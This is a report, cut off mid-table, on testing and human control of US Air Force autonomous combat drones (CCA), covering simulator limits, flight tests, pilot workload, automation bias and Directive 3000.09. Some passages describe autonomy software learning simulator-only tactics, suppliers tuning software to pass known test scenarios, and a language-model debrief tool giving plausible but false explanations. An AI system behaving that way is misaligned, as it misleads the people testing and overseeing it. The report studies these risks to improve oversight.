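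Those 100 computers could run 3,000 simulated ten-minute engagements in five hours. However, the runs are not independent evidence about war, because they all rely on the same models of aircraft, sensors and enemies. If the simulator leaves out a form of jamming, more runs will not show whether that jamming would make the software fail.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator hides a flaw that would cause failure in 1 in 10 real engagements. The expected failure rate in combat is at least 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, even after a million clean simulator runs. Only evidence from outside the simulator can lower that figure. Test flights help, but they are not fully independent of each other if they share the same range, opposing pilots and few tactics.

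### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

Public tests of combat autonomy have moved from one-on-one gunfights in a simulator to several real aircraft working together.

| Test | Setting and opponent | Who ran it | Safety arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, August 2020 | Simulated F-16s, flown by rival programs and then by a human pilot | DARPA, with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory | None needed |
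| X-62A, September 2023 | A modified F-16 against a crewed F-16 | DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School | Safety pilots aboard, with rules on separation |
| VENOM, from 2024 | Modified F-16s in Florida, no opponent announced | The Air Force | A pilot aboard who can stop the software |
| BQM-177A, December 2025 | Two target drones against two simulated adversaries | The Navy, with Shield AI as lead integrator | A sea range, with nobody aboard |
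| FQ-44A formation, October 2026 | Two CCA, opponent not announced | The Air Force, using Shield AI's software | A Nevada test range, with nobody aboard |

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited eight teams to write programs for the AlphaDogfight Trials. The simulated aircraft had guns but no missiles, and a program won by keeping its opponent in its line of fire. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Shield AI bought Heron the following year.

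The 5–0 score impressed people outside the field more than it should have. Even if the five fights were independent, it shows with 95% confidence only that the program would win more than about 55% of such fights. The program also received the other aircraft's exact position, which no real sensor provides. It favoured head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules restrict because they risk a collision. The pilot also had little time in five short fights to find a weakness in the program.

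DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program tested autonomous dogfighting on a real aircraft, the X-62A. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software during that period. It flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting from defensive positions and working up to head-on passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

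In April 2024, DARPA and the Air Force said that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but did not say who won. The flights are good evidence that learned software can manoeuvre hard near another aircraft while obeying safety rules. They provide much less evidence about whether it fought well, and none about missiles or jamming.

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond visual range.

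### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

VENOM, an Air Force project at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, lets autonomy developers experiment with real F-16s. The Air Force announced six aircraft for the project, and the first three arrived in April 2024. A pilot on board can start or stop the software in flight, so developers can try an immature behaviour without relying on it to keep the aircraft safe.

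VENOM is meant to gather flight data on autonomy quickly, but the Air Force has described this purpose in more detail than the results. Having a pilot aboard makes experiments safer but also restricts them, because testers will not let the software try something that might kill the pilot. An F-16 also turns, accelerates and appears on radar differently from a CCA, so a tactic that depends on being hard to detect might fail on a VENOM F-16 but work on an FQ-42A.

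Increment 1 is mainly for combat beyond visual range, which is harder to learn and to test than dogfighting. In a dogfight, each side can usually see the other and finds out within seconds whether a move worked. At long range, radar tracks appear and vanish, so the software has to act on incomplete information. A missile fired from 30 nautical miles might take 50 seconds to arrive, so it also takes longer to see whether a decision was right.

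DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program deals with long-range combat involving several aircraft working together. It plans to start with F-16 test aircraft under human supervision, then move to uncrewed aircraft. The program works on both tactics and simulations. DARPA wants the simulations to run quickly, represent their own uncertainty and improve as real data comes in. Spending money on the simulations is sensible because developers will train and judge most long-range tactics in them.

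Nobody fires live missiles at crewed aircraft in these tests, so a computer calculates whether each shot would have hit. "Kills" in a long-range exercise therefore depend partly on the missile model, even when every aircraft is real.

### Two aircraft under one program

A CCA will rarely fight alone, and two aircraft can make mistakes that one cannot, such as chasing the same target, leaving the same gap uncovered, or turning into each other's path.

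An early test used the Navy's target drones. Shield AI (2026) describes a first flight in August 2025 to check the drones' control laws and basic behaviours, followed in December by the patrol against two simulated adversaries at Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Shield AI supplied the autonomy and also managed the aircraft modifications, payloads and technical coordination, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* (2026). That is normal for a development project, but it means Shield AI ran much of the test of its own product.

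According to The Aviationist, Anduril's Jason Levin said in February 2026 that the later phases of CCA testing would include multi-aircraft flights and work with crewed fighters. The multi-aircraft flights began on 26 October. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two of Anduril's FQ-44As flew under Hivemind at the Nevada Test and Training Range. They held formation and carried out coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range. The announcement followed on 9 November.

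According to an AI-generated summary on the magazine's website, an operator on the ground gave general instructions and did not have to guide the aircraft continuously. If so, Hivemind was coordinating the pair itself, an advance on the single-aircraft test cards of February. The summary lists larger formations, limited communications and electronic warfare as subjects for future tests.

The public accounts leave out any scores, who wrote the scenario, and whether the aircraft faced any opponent, real or simulated. A rehearsed pincer movement could look identical from the ground to one the jets devised in response to a surprise attack. Comoglio attributes the announcement to Shield AI, which is competing for the Increment 1 software contract. The flight shows that Hivemind can coordinate two CCA on a test range, but nobody outside the program can yet tell how well the pair would fight.

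The two AIM-120 shots tested something different. The YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a "digital target", so the test could reveal a fault in the launch sequence. It couldn't show how the aircraft would handle an enemy that behaved unexpectedly, because a target that exists only in software behaves as its programmers expect.

### What happened at Emerald Flag

Public information about Emerald Flag covers only the aircraft's journey to the exercise. On 3 December, the Air Force confirmed that CCA had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to take part. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers had spotted two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, which landed at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force had published no results by 5 December.

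The trip itself gave useful evidence about range and logistics, but none about tactics. Neither type can refuel in the air, and the distance is about 1,785 miles. Federal rules also restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly, so the Air Force needed clearances. Trevithick and Altman assume that crewed aircraft escorted the drones.

Emerald Flag should be harder to stage-manage than a supplier's demonstration. The Air Force's 96th Test Wing has led the exercise since 2020, usually focusing on networks and command and control. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that CCA would join older and newer crewed fighters there in an attack on enemy air power. The exercise would be the program's first live attempt at a complete sequence of combat tasks, and its first large exercise "for real".

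Bartlett also said the attack would be small. He expected to learn about pilots' trust in the aircraft and about basic matters, such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target work. Those are reasonable aims for a first attempt, because the aircraft can't carry out a tactic if it never receives the order.

Even a flawless exercise would show little about how much CCA add to a force. To measure that, the Air Force would have to fly the same mission several times with CCA and several times without them, against opponents who were free to change their plans. One small attack does not provide that comparison. Safety rules would also keep aircraft apart in ways that would not apply in a war, and no exercise can reproduce an enemy's secret weapons.

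Boeing's MQ-28, a similar drone first developed for Australia, had joined a large Pacific exercise earlier in the year, and the Experimental Operations Unit also took part. The MQ-28 is outside the CCA program, so its performance is not evidence about the Increment 1 software.

### Why simulated results may not survive in flight

Software learns whatever works in its simulator, including tactics that work only there. If the simulated radar never loses a track in a turn, the software may learn to turn sharply while guiding a missile. A real radar might lose the target during that turn, wasting the shot.

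A small error can also reverse the choice between two tactics. Suppose one tactic fires four missiles from long range, each with an assumed 40% chance of hitting, and the other waits to fire two from closer in, at 60% each. If the shots are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

long range: 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%

closer in: 1 − 0.4² = 84%

The long-range tactic does better in the simulator. But if the true chance of a long-range hit is 25%, that tactic succeeds only 68% of the time, and the software has learned the worse tactic. No one could detect this mistake from the simulated results.

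Developers reduce the risk by varying the simulator. They can train the software with radars that lose tracks, radios that delay messages and missiles that miss more often than expected, so that it can't rely on any one set of assumptions. This usually makes the software more robust but may also make it too cautious, and engineers still have to think of the right things to vary.

The other safeguard is to compare simulation with flight. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), evaluates whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible". DOT&E therefore accepts simulation, but wants testers to keep checking the models against physical tests for as long as the models are in use.

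The F-35's operational testers used a simulation facility called the Joint Simulation Environment to create dense enemy defences that they could not reproduce in the open air. DOT&E judged the facility critical to an adequate evaluation. It has also reported gaps in the ability of the Pentagon's test ranges to test long-range attacks that depend on networks of aircraft and sensors, which is how CCA are supposed to fight.

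Engineers most need a simulator for combat they cannot stage in real flight, such as eight CCA against a modern air defence network. They can check its accuracy only against flights they are able to carry out, such as two CCA against two friendly fighters. Good agreement in these simpler tests is some evidence that the simulator will be accurate in the harder case, but it is far from proof.

### Ways of looking for bad behaviour

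Testers cannot try everything, so they have to choose situations that are likely to expose faults. One approach is to choose a set of runs that includes every pair of values, such as heavy jamming with low fuel. For the nine-factor patrol, this takes at least 40 runs, because direction has eight values and height has five, and usually not many more. Testing every combination of all nine factors would take 207,360. The smaller set finds most faults that need only two conditions to trigger them, but it could miss a fault that also needs a particular enemy missile. DOT&E promotes planned experiments of this general kind as a way to learn more from scarce flights.

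When engineers can define a limit exactly, they can sometimes replace sampling with a formal check, which tries to prove mathematically that no permitted input can make the software do something forbidden, such as request a route through a closed zone. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved such properties for experimental neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, far fewer than many modern networks, and the proofs become much harder as networks grow. For larger software, run-time assurance is usually more practical, though neither method can prove that a tactic is good.

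Adversarial testing is better suited to tactics. Testers build an opponent whose only purpose is to beat the software and which learns from each attempt. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. These programs won by finding odd positions that KataGo misjudged, even though they were not good at Go in general.

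An air combat program could have similar blind spots, and ordinary tests against competent pilots might never find them. The Air Force could give a team a copy of each supplier's product and several weeks to defeat it in simulation, then test the most worrying cases in flight. If the team found no blind spots, that would not prove there were none, but it would be stronger evidence if the team had plenty of time and computing power.

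Engineers can test a new version more cheaply by feeding it the sensor readings and orders recorded on an old flight and comparing its decisions with those of the previous version. Real recordings contain noise and oddities that a simulator may lack, but they can't respond to the new version's decisions. If it turns left where the old one turned right, the recorded enemy continues as though the CCA had turned right, and the rest of the recording soon becomes meaningless. Replay therefore works well for checking what the software recognises and what it does first, but engineers need a simulator to find out how the fight would have ended.

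### Field early or test first

The Air Force wants operators to use the software early and improve it as they go. The exercise at Creech was meant mainly to develop tactics, and also to take CCA out of what the U.S. Air Force called "sterile test environments". It also tested a faster process for operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

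The argument for this approach is strong. Operators notice problems that engineers overlook, and nobody writing requirements in 2026 will anticipate what an enemy does in 2030. By the end of a long test campaign, the supplier would already have replaced the software being tested. CCA also carry no crew, so the Air Force can accept more risk with them than with a new crewed fighter.

The argument is weaker for rare failures, which operators may never see in peacetime, and for war, because their opponents in training follow safety rules. The risk also extends beyond the drones, since a fighter pilot who relies on a CCA to cover one side could die if it doesn't.

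People who want independent testing first also worry about who interprets the results. A program office with a deadline and a supplier with a contract at stake both have reasons to interpret an ambiguous test flight as a success. DOT&E is outside the services and reports to Congress as well as the Secretary of Defense, so it has less to lose if a test goes badly.

The Navy planned to support a production decision on the MQ-25A, an uncrewed tanker, with data from a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for. DOT&E found this inadequate. The prototype differed from the Navy's design in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network architecture, and Boeing had flown it with its own ground station instead of the one the fleet would use. CCA testers also have to judge whether results apply to the fielded system when they come from a Y-prefixed prototype or an operator's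 console that squadrons will not have.

But independent testing has not always been finished before aircraft were built in large numbers. DOT&E completed its report on the F-35's initial operational testing in early 2024 to inform the decision on full-rate production, and Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 of the jets by then. If CCA followed that pattern, the Air Force could have its whole planned fleet of 500 before DOT&E completed its report.

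The two camps agree more on method than their slogans suggest. DOT&E now wants to use data from suppliers' tests and from operators' early use of minimum viable products, and to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. It also wants properly designed surveys of operators, because surveys are often the only way to measure workload and frustration. Such surveys would be especially useful for CCA, where pilots' opinions affect what the software suppliers earn.

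GAO has a similar view. It compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models linked to the real product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for software programs and urgent needs reflected some of these practices, but those that govern most weapons spending largely did not. GAO also wants programs to begin with mature technology, and in its 2026 assessment it found that 18 of 40 programs on a faster acquisition path had started without it.

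The remaining disagreement is over how much authority independent testers should have. Even if they join early, a service under pressure may field software they consider unready if they can only advise. Letting them block every release could delay an urgent fix. A reasonable compromise would let operators fly new versions freely in training but require an independent verdict before a squadron relied on a new combat behaviour in war. A named official would have to sign any emergency exception.

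That would require more testers, but the Pentagon has been cutting them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff.

GAO and DOT&E have published little about CCA specifically. GAO's 2026 assessment has no chapter on the program, and the introduction to DOT&E's annual report discusses autonomy only in general terms. Their findings on other weapons suggest where the evidence for CCA is likely to be weak, but they are not assessments of Sidekick, Hivemind or Lattice.

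A small independent team could usefully test autonomy software if the Air Force gave it a private collection of scenarios. The team would run each new version through them and tell suppliers only how many scenarios the software failed and in what broad category. If suppliers saw the scenarios, they could tune their software to pass those and little else. Even the scores would reveal something about the scenarios over time, so the team would have to keep writing new ones, preferably with help from pilots who had just found a way to beat the last version.

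## How flying, sensing and targeting are divided between pilot and machine

The requirements testers should set for mission autonomy depend on which decisions it makes and which it leaves to the pilot. According to Military Times (2026), the aim is to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. The Air Force has not published a full list of which decisions belong to the pilot and which to the software. Accounts of its flights contain a good deal about who controls the flying, less about the sensors, and very little about how a CCA picks out targets.

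### Authority, function by function

In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, proposed one way to divide the work. It groups an uncrewed aircraft's functions into core flying (controlling the aircraft and navigating), mission tasks and teamwork, then grades each group from 1, for minimal automation, to 5, for full autonomy. The proposal is not Air Force policy, but its separate grades are clearer than a single label such as "semi-autonomous", because an aircraft can be at level 5 for flying and level 2 for handling targets.

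The table applies the same idea to CCA. A dagger marks an entry inferred from how A-GRA divides the work. The other entries are based on public descriptions or flights, some of which used other aircraft. Defense Department policy separately governs permission to release a weapon.

| Function | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Ground operator | Ground operator | Flight autonomy, by refusing; ground operator† |
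| Formation | A human asks for it; mission autonomy works out the positions† | No separate approval† | Pilot or ground operator† |
| Avoiding collision | Mission autonomy, with flight autonomy as a backstop† | Nobody, for lack of time† | Flight autonomy† |
| Route | Mission autonomy | Flight autonomy, within the airframe's limits | Pilot, by moving waypoints |
| Sensor pointing | Mission autonomy | No separate approval† | Pilot† |
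| Emissions (radar, radio, jamming) | Mission autonomy, within the pilot's limits† | Pilot, for jamming† | Pilot† |
| Identifying and ranking targets | Mission autonomy† | Pilot† | Pilot† |
| Evasion | Mission autonomy† | Nobody beforehand† | Flight autonomy, if the turn is too tight; pilot, if there is time† |

The evidence is best for flying. *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that operators ran the YFQ-44A's flights from a ruggedised laptop in the April exercise at Edwards. The evidence on routes is also fairly clear, because an F-22 pilot moved an MQ-20's waypoints in February. Stassis reports that in October the YFQ-44A's software interpreted an F-22 pilot's directives in real time.

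The main public evidence on how sensing is divided between pilot and machine is a remark by David Alexander of General Atomics about an MQ-20 flight. He said the autonomy used onboard sensors "to make independent decisions", according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. That could mean anything from choosing a radar angle to choosing which aircraft to follow.

Emissions need tighter limits than sensor pointing because an enemy can detect them. A CCA that switches on its radar at the wrong moment may reveal the F-22 behind it. Aerospace Testing International describes Lockheed Martin trials in which AI agents carried out simulated electronic attacks while a virtual fighter acted as battle manager. The virtual fighter followed a script, so the trials provide no evidence about when a real pilot would want to be asked for approval.

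The entries for collision and evasion reflect how little time there is to react. Two aircraft 3 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second would meet in five seconds, too soon for a pilot to read and answer a message. Evasion still needs limits set in advance, because a CCA that turns away from a missile leaves its part of the sky unguarded and might turn towards the pilot it is meant to protect.

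Every entry for targets is an inference. Software that only ranks targets can still strongly influence what happens to them. If it lists five tracks and a busy pilot looks at only the top two, the software has in practice ruled out the other three.

### Three ways to direct an aircraft

A pilot can command each action, such as a turn to a new heading, or the software can propose an action and wait for the pilot to approve or reject it. The pilot can also set a task with limits, watch, and intervene if something looks wrong. The Mitchell Institute calls this last arrangement having a human "on the loop" instead of "in the loop".

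The practical difference is in how the aircraft behaves when the pilot does nothing. A CCA under direct command continues with its last order, one that needs approval waits, and one with a delegated task acts.

A single sortie could use all three:

1. A ground operator orders the take-off.
2. Once the CCA is airborne, an F-22 pilot gives it a box of sky to guard, with a minimum height and its radar off. The mission autonomy plans the patrol by itself.
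3. A friendly tanker strays close, and the pilot orders the CCA to turn south at once.
4. Back on patrol, the CCA picks up an unknown aircraft with its passive sensors. It proposes switching on its radar, and waits.
5. The pilot agrees. The unknown aircraft fires a missile, and the CCA turns away without asking.

The CCA waits for permission at step 4 and acts alone at step 5. A pilot who loses track of this change may wait for a request that never comes, or assume the CCA has acted when it is waiting for an answer. The display therefore has to show which arrangement currently applies to each function.

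Dudek and Schulte (2022), in *Meaningful Guidance of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, point out that to delegate well, a pilot has to convey both the task and how to share it among the aircraft. For example, the order "Guard this box", sent to four CCA, does not specify which aircraft watches the east side.

### A hundred seconds

Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 300 metres per second have a closing speed of 600 metres per second, so they cover a 60-kilometre gap in 100 seconds. If a pilot with four CCA has to make one decision for each, and each decision takes 15 seconds, the four decisions take 60 of those 100 seconds. The pilot gets to the fourth CCA after 45 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by 27 kilometres.

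The share of time that the drones take up is

share = N × d × t / T

where N is the number of aircraft, d the decisions that each one needs, t the seconds per decision and T the time available. Delegation can reduce d or t. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, found that French aircrew with some practice took about 6 seconds to judge a drone's proposal. The table uses that figure for approvals. The other times are invented.

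| How the pilot directs four CCA | Time spent | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-second decision per aircraft | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Two 15-second decisions per aircraft | 120 seconds | None; 20 seconds short |
| One 6-second approval per aircraft | 24 seconds | 76 seconds |
| One 15-second task for the whole group, then two 5-second checks | 25 seconds | 75 seconds |

The last two rows free about the same amount of time, but they leave the pilot with different information. A pilot who gives four approvals knows what each aircraft proposed, but not which options the software left out, while a pilot who sets a group task knows only the general plan. If the checks are 30 seconds apart, a CCA that turns the wrong way just after one of them can fly unnoticed for half a minute, while the two sides close by another 18 kilometres. Before giving a useful order, the pilot then has to work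 out where the aircraft is and why it went there, which could easily take longer than 15 seconds.

Averages also hide bunching. Four CCA that detect the same missile launch may all need an answer in the same few seconds.

### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Bunching showed up in a study of nine former military pilots, who each flew a simulated fighter and commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft. They had ten minutes to destroy the enemy before a friendly bomber arrived. They gave the drones orders ranging from "turn left" to "attack target", and could override what the drones did. Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, timed the pilots' actions from video and used the results to build a computer model of pilot workload.

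At 60 on the model's workload scale, a pilot has more to do than anyone could do well. Average workload was about 42 with the drones and 34 without them, so the pilot usually had capacity to spare. But in a typical run, workload rose just above 60 when a radio call arrived during an attack. Real peaks would probably be higher, because real missions involve many radio calls and the model didn't include the strain of hard manoeuvring.

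In the model, supervising drones also adds to the pilot's workload. Giving a drone a high-level order counts as 6.6 points, and deciding whether to override one counts as 11.2. An average of 1.6 enemy aircraft survived with the drones, compared with 3.8 without them. This is weak evidence for teaming itself, because the lone fighter in the comparison was outnumbered four to one.

Officials and companies have since claimed that pilots can direct larger groups. Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more CCA than the service had expected, and with fairly simple autonomy. *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the number is classified. Lockheed Martin's chief executive said the same day that an F-35 could already control eight. Neither man described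 the tasks or how often pilots made mistakes.

Flights have involved far smaller groups. Crewed fighters flew beside both CCA types in the summer of 2026 without controlling them, and in October an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that F-35 pilots controlled several CCA at once in the Joint Simulation Environment, but it gives no scores.

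The number of CCA one pilot can manage depends on the task. A pilot might manage eight on patrol but struggle with two in a fight. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) tested people who each supervised many delivery drones for an hour, with bad weather and crewed aircraft passing nearby. Their workload generally stayed in the normal range. But those drones rarely need help and do not come under fire, and their supervisors are not flying a fighter at the same time.

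Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, was less optimistic than Kunkel. "I think we risk drowning people in the data", he said on 1 December 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Both generals may be right, since simple autonomy can make orders quick to give even though every extra aircraft sends the pilot more information to absorb.

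### Checking the machine, or trusting it

Pilot approval protects against bad proposals only if pilots can tell which are bad. Hurault and colleagues tested this with 40 French military aircrew, average age 24, who flew low over terrain in a virtual-reality simulator for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds they saw a drone image with a statement about where a target lay relative to a landmark, and had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

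At first the participants were wrong about half the time, which is little better than guessing because half of the statements were true. Eighteen of them then practised on 160 examples for 45 minutes. The next day this group was wrong 25% of the time and answered in 6.0 seconds, down from 7.5. The 22 who had not practised were wrong 43% of the time and took 7.1 seconds. The task tested how well people read a picture, not whether they could recognise an enemy, so the error rates don't carry over to real targets. But it does show that a human check can be nearly worthless until people have trained for it.

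Even pilots trained to check the software's proposals may come to accept them all. Suppose the software is right in 95 of every 100 proposals, and a pilot misjudges a quarter of the good ones and a quarter of the bad. The pilot stops about four of the five bad proposals but also rejects about 24 good ones, so the pilot is right 75% of the time and the software 95%. Pilots will notice that they do better by agreeing, and may stop checking, a habit researchers call automation bias. All five bad proposals, which the human check is meant to catch, then get through.

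In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) of CAE, a flight simulator maker, studied how such trust builds up. Their 28 participants, half military pilots and half people with little or no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four CCA against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, the CCA's combined sensors gave a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of them decoys. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the recommendation against each aircraft's own sensor data, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

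Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. The average was 3.8 when the advice was good throughout or only at first, and 2.4 when it was bad throughout or only at first. A change in the quality of the advice partway through a mission did not significantly change their trust. If this is right, a CCA that performs well for the first ten minutes could keep a pilot's confidence after jamming has begun to mislead its sensors.

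The result needs to be replicated because the paper describes its third mission inconsistently. The text says the mission had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, but the table of missions lists all five as bad. The finding about first impressions depends on the text being correct.

Pilots also scored slightly higher than the others on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology (4.0 against 3.6 out of 5). They were about 17 years older on average, so age or flying experience might explain the difference. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that fighter pilots will be sceptical by nature. The pilots who, according to Colonel Helfrich, wanted less control after hundreds of simulated runs may have good reason to trust the software, but if those runs seldom included failures, they had little chance to learn when to doubt it.

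### Tablets and other displays

Most pilots in these tests have used a tablet. An F-22 pilot first used one to control an MQ-20 on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The tablet worked with the F-22's GRACE software environment, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

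Tablets are more popular with engineers than with pilots. Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot at Raytheon, told TWZ in 2022 that pilots don't want another thing to look at in the cockpit. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the distance to another aircraft shrinks by 3 kilometres while a pilot looks down for five seconds. But giving pilots a tablet is quicker than changing the central program that runs a fighter's own displays.

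Raytheon also tried voice commands. Fino thought this was easier than building a household voice assistant, because pilots already speak to their wingmen in a small, fixed vocabulary. He conceded that a pilot in a dogfight may get excited and use the wrong words. In Europe, BAE Systems is studying how to direct CCA from the large display planned for the Typhoon fighter, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts*. Pilots would see the drones on the same screen as their other information, which would leave less space for each.

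A better screen does not reduce the number of decisions the pilot must make. Lockheed Martin's 2022 concept had the drones work largely in the background and involve the pilot only for certain tactical questions. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, Heilemann and Schulte tested an adaptive assistant with German Air Force pilots. It can offer a hint, simplify the task of guiding the drones, or take over that task. Taking over relieves the pilot when relief matters most, but it also shifts authority to the machine when the pilot is least likely to notice.

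### Debriefing the software

Fighter pilots learn much of their trade in the debrief, where they review a flight and ask one another why they acted as they did. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that Air Force officials count debrief tools as part of the CCA weapon system. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model what the autonomy did at a given time and place, and why. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this capability is still in development.

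Recorded messages can settle most questions about what happened, but the reasons are harder to establish. The language model would probably not be the software that flew the aircraft, so it would read the records and write a plausible explanation, which might not be the actual reason.

Suppose a CCA leaves its patrol and turns north because its fuel has dropped below a set level and its planner has begun the trip home. The records show the low fuel, but they also show an enemy aircraft to the north. The language model answers that the CCA turned to keep its radar on the enemy. This answer fits the records but is wrong, and on the next sortie the pilots may count on the CCA to follow an enemy that it will not follow.

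If the planner uses fixed rules, it can record which rule it applied. A neural network has no such rule, but engineers can test an explanation of its behavior by changing one fact and running the same software again. If they delete the enemy aircraft from the recording and the CCA still turns north, the enemy aircraft doesn't explain the turn. If they add fuel and the CCA stays on patrol, fuel was at least part of the cause. A debriefing tool could run these tests automatically and label any untested reason as a guess. Such a tool would be easier to add if suppliers planned for it early, and Dudek and Schulte recommend that drone software leave room for an explanation component.

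Cropsey wants people to be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs" of the autonomy software. But intuition is a poor test of an explanation, because a false reason can feel as natural as the true one. A supplier's fee also depends partly on operators' opinions, so a tool that gives satisfying answers could raise the fee even if the answers are false.

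## Who decides to fire: views on weapons release under Directive 3000.09

The Air Force says that a human will make every decision to release a weapon from a CCA. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is looser and lets the department field weapons that choose their own targets if they pass certain tests and reviews. The Air Force could therefore drop its promise without breaking the directive.

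### Which version applies

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive's core did not change in 2023, and Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change".

The next revision may be bigger. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published by 5 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued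 a new version without publishing it. By law it must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but that law doesn't require it to tell the public.

The 2023 text is therefore the latest version that outsiders can use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described it as current policy in March.

### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by what the human does, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Autonomous weapons include "operator-supervised" ones, which an operator can watch and stop.

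Much depends on the word "select". Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator selects the target. A missile that guides itself to an aircraft a pilot has selected is semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that these definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

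Directive 3000.09 requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who selects each target, although many news reports have said it does. A 2018 US government paper explains that no single level of judgment is appropriate everywhere, and that the level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander may exercise it well before a shot, for example by approving an area and a time limit.

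The directive imposes some firm duties. Whoever authorises the weapon's use must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays. Testers must check that it works against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must stop or ask for more instructions. But the directive never defines "appropriate", so it is hard to prove that a particular design allows too little human judgment.

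Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

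- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which, if they are on an uncrewed aircraft, must not pick new targets after losing contact with the operator
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against such objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, which can include jamming

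The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the review, so the weapon still has to satisfy the law of war and the directive's other requirements. The directive also requires retesting after changes, including those caused by machine learning.

### Four ways for a CCA to fire

The Pentagon has not published a classification of CCA under the directive. The table applies the directive's wording to four cases.

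| Case | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
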